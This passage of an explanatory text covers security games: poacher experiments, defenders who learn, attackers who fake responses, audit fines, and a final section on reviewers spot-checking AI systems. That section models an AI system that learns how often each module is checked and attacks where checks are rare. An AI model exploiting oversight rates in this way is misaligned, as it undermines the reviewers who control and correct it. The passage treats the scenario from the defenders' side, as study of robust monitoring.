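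Even with this correction, the existing models did significantly worse than maximin in the second round. On one map, the defender's average payoff was −5.26 with the corrected SUQR and −0.18 with maximin. On another map, SUQR needed all five rounds to make up its early loss, and the other existing models never did. More data of the same kind would not have helped much, because the poachers had seen only a narrow range of coverage in the first round.

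The poachers also learned. After a successful attack, 75% chose a similar target in the next round, compared with 52% after a failure. Kar and colleagues built a new model, SHARP, that treats a target as more attractive if attacks on similar ones have succeeded and less attractive if they have failed. It gives this adjustment little weight in early rounds. SHARP did better than the other models in every round after the first, although in the second round its payoff on the first of those maps was only slightly better than maximin's, at −0.10.

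### Defenders who start without a model

Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2018), in *Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games*, point out that a computed defence is only as good as the description of the game it is based on. In their earlier paper, *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity*, the defender learns from the attacker's responses instead. A simple search with two targets illustrates this. The shop starts by covering the vault half the time. It raises that share if the thief attacks the vault and lowers it if he attacks the till. Ten such tests find the coverage at which he switches targets to within about 0.1 percentage points.

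This works only if the thief responds as well as he can. A quantal-response thief chooses almost at random near the switching point, so each test would take many attacks. A thief can also fake his responses to mislead a learning defender, as *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019) shows. For example, he could act as if the vault were worth 1 to him and the till 4. The shop would conclude that covering the vault more than 20% of the time makes him prefer the till, and would settle on slightly more than 20%. He could then rob the vault for an average gain of about 3.2, four times his equilibrium payoff.

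*Commitment Without Regrets* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2015) considers a defender who faces a sequence of different attackers, which may be the worst possible sequence. It gives methods whose average regret shrinks towards zero over time. Because attackers respond to the coverage they see, regret has to compare the defender's loss with what the best fixed coverage would have lost once attackers had responded to it. Suppose the guard stays at the vault for 100 days and a perfect thief robs the till every day, for a total loss of 100. If the guard had stayed at the till, the thief would have robbed the vault instead, for a total loss of 400. The best fixed coverage would have lost 80, so the regret is 20.

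A defender also has infinitely many coverages to choose from but needs to compare only a few. Each type of thief switches targets at one coverage of the vault. Between neighbouring switching points, no type changes targets, so the average loss changes linearly and is lowest at one end. With ten known types of thief, the shop has to compare at most 22 coverages: zero, 100%, and one just below and one just above each switching point. If the shop learns after each attack which type it faced, the multiplicative weights algorithm keeps its average regret over 10,000 attacks to about 0.1. If it sees only which target the thief attacked, learning takes longer.

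As in debate training, these guarantees compare the defender only with the best fixed plan, which may be poor if the attackers keep improving.

### Audits with penalties

Audit games add a punishment to the security game, and the auditor chooses both what to inspect and how severe the punishment is. Sinha and colleagues report that researchers have applied audit games to privacy audits in US hospitals.

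Suppose an employee would gain 4 from reading a celebrity's records and 1 from reading a neighbour's, and an auditor can check only one of the two each day. Without a fine, this is the game of the vault and the till, and the employee expects to gain 0.8. If the fine is 2 and the auditor checks the celebrity's records two thirds of the time, the employee expects to gain nothing from reading either. With any larger fine, a perfectly rational employee would read neither.

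Deterring an imperfectly rational employee would take a much larger fine. With a fine of 2, the employee's three options (reading one file, reading the other or reading neither) are each worth zero, so under quantal response the employee breaks the rules two thirds of the time, whatever λ is. If λ is 1, a fine of 10 reduces the rate to about 4%. These figures assume that the auditor carries out the announced inspections, which the verifier's dilemma can make hard to guarantee.

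### Overseeing AI systems

Much of this set-up fits the oversight of AI systems. Reviewers can check only part of what a system produces. The system may learn from documents, or from its rewards in training, how often they check each kind of work. Nobody knows how well it would choose what to attack. Reviewers who check a payment module and a logging module face the shop's problem, with the payment module as the vault and the logging module as the till.

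The numbers fitted to people are much less likely to carry over to AI attackers. None of these experiments included one, and the weights changed even between online players and experts, and between games with 8 targets and games with 24. A system that can calculate an expected payoff has no obvious reason to misjudge probabilities as the poachers did.

The quantal response formula may still be useful. Some training methods maximise a system's reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. If the bonus has weight τ and training succeeds completely, the system's choices follow the formula exactly, with λ = 1/τ. In practice, training rarely reaches that point, and λ would differ between systems.

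Relying on a model fitted to a weak attacker becomes risky as the attacker grows more skilled. Suppose the reviewers estimate that λ is 1 and check the payment module 93% of the time. If they are right, their average loss is 0.71, compared with 0.80 at the equilibrium. A new version of the system with a λ of about 2.1 removes this advantage, and against a perfect attacker they lose 0.93. Before that version arrived, the reviewers would see from their records a policy that seemed to be working well. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with settings close to the standard equilibrium and adjusting them as evidence comes in. That is sensible for AI systems too, but the reviewers would also have to move back towards the equilibrium with each more capable version, before they had any data on it.

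In this example, the reviewers can calculate the equilibrium from their own possible losses, without knowing anything about the attacker. It limits their expected loss to 0.8, whatever the system's goals and however well it chooses. Against an attacker with a λ of 1, using the equilibrium adds about 0.09 to their expected loss per attack. The reviewers still need to know how much harm an attack on each module would do, which may be difficult.

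Tambe's group also saw every attack in its experiments. Reviewers usually don't, and may learn only about the attacks that an inspection catches. Suppose a system attacks each module 50 times while reviewers check the modules at their equilibrium rates. They catch 40 attacks on the payment module and 10 on the logging module, so the system appears to prefer the payment module by four to one. The reviewers can correct for this by dividing the number of attacks caught on each module by the share of the time they check it, but only if they check every module some of the time.
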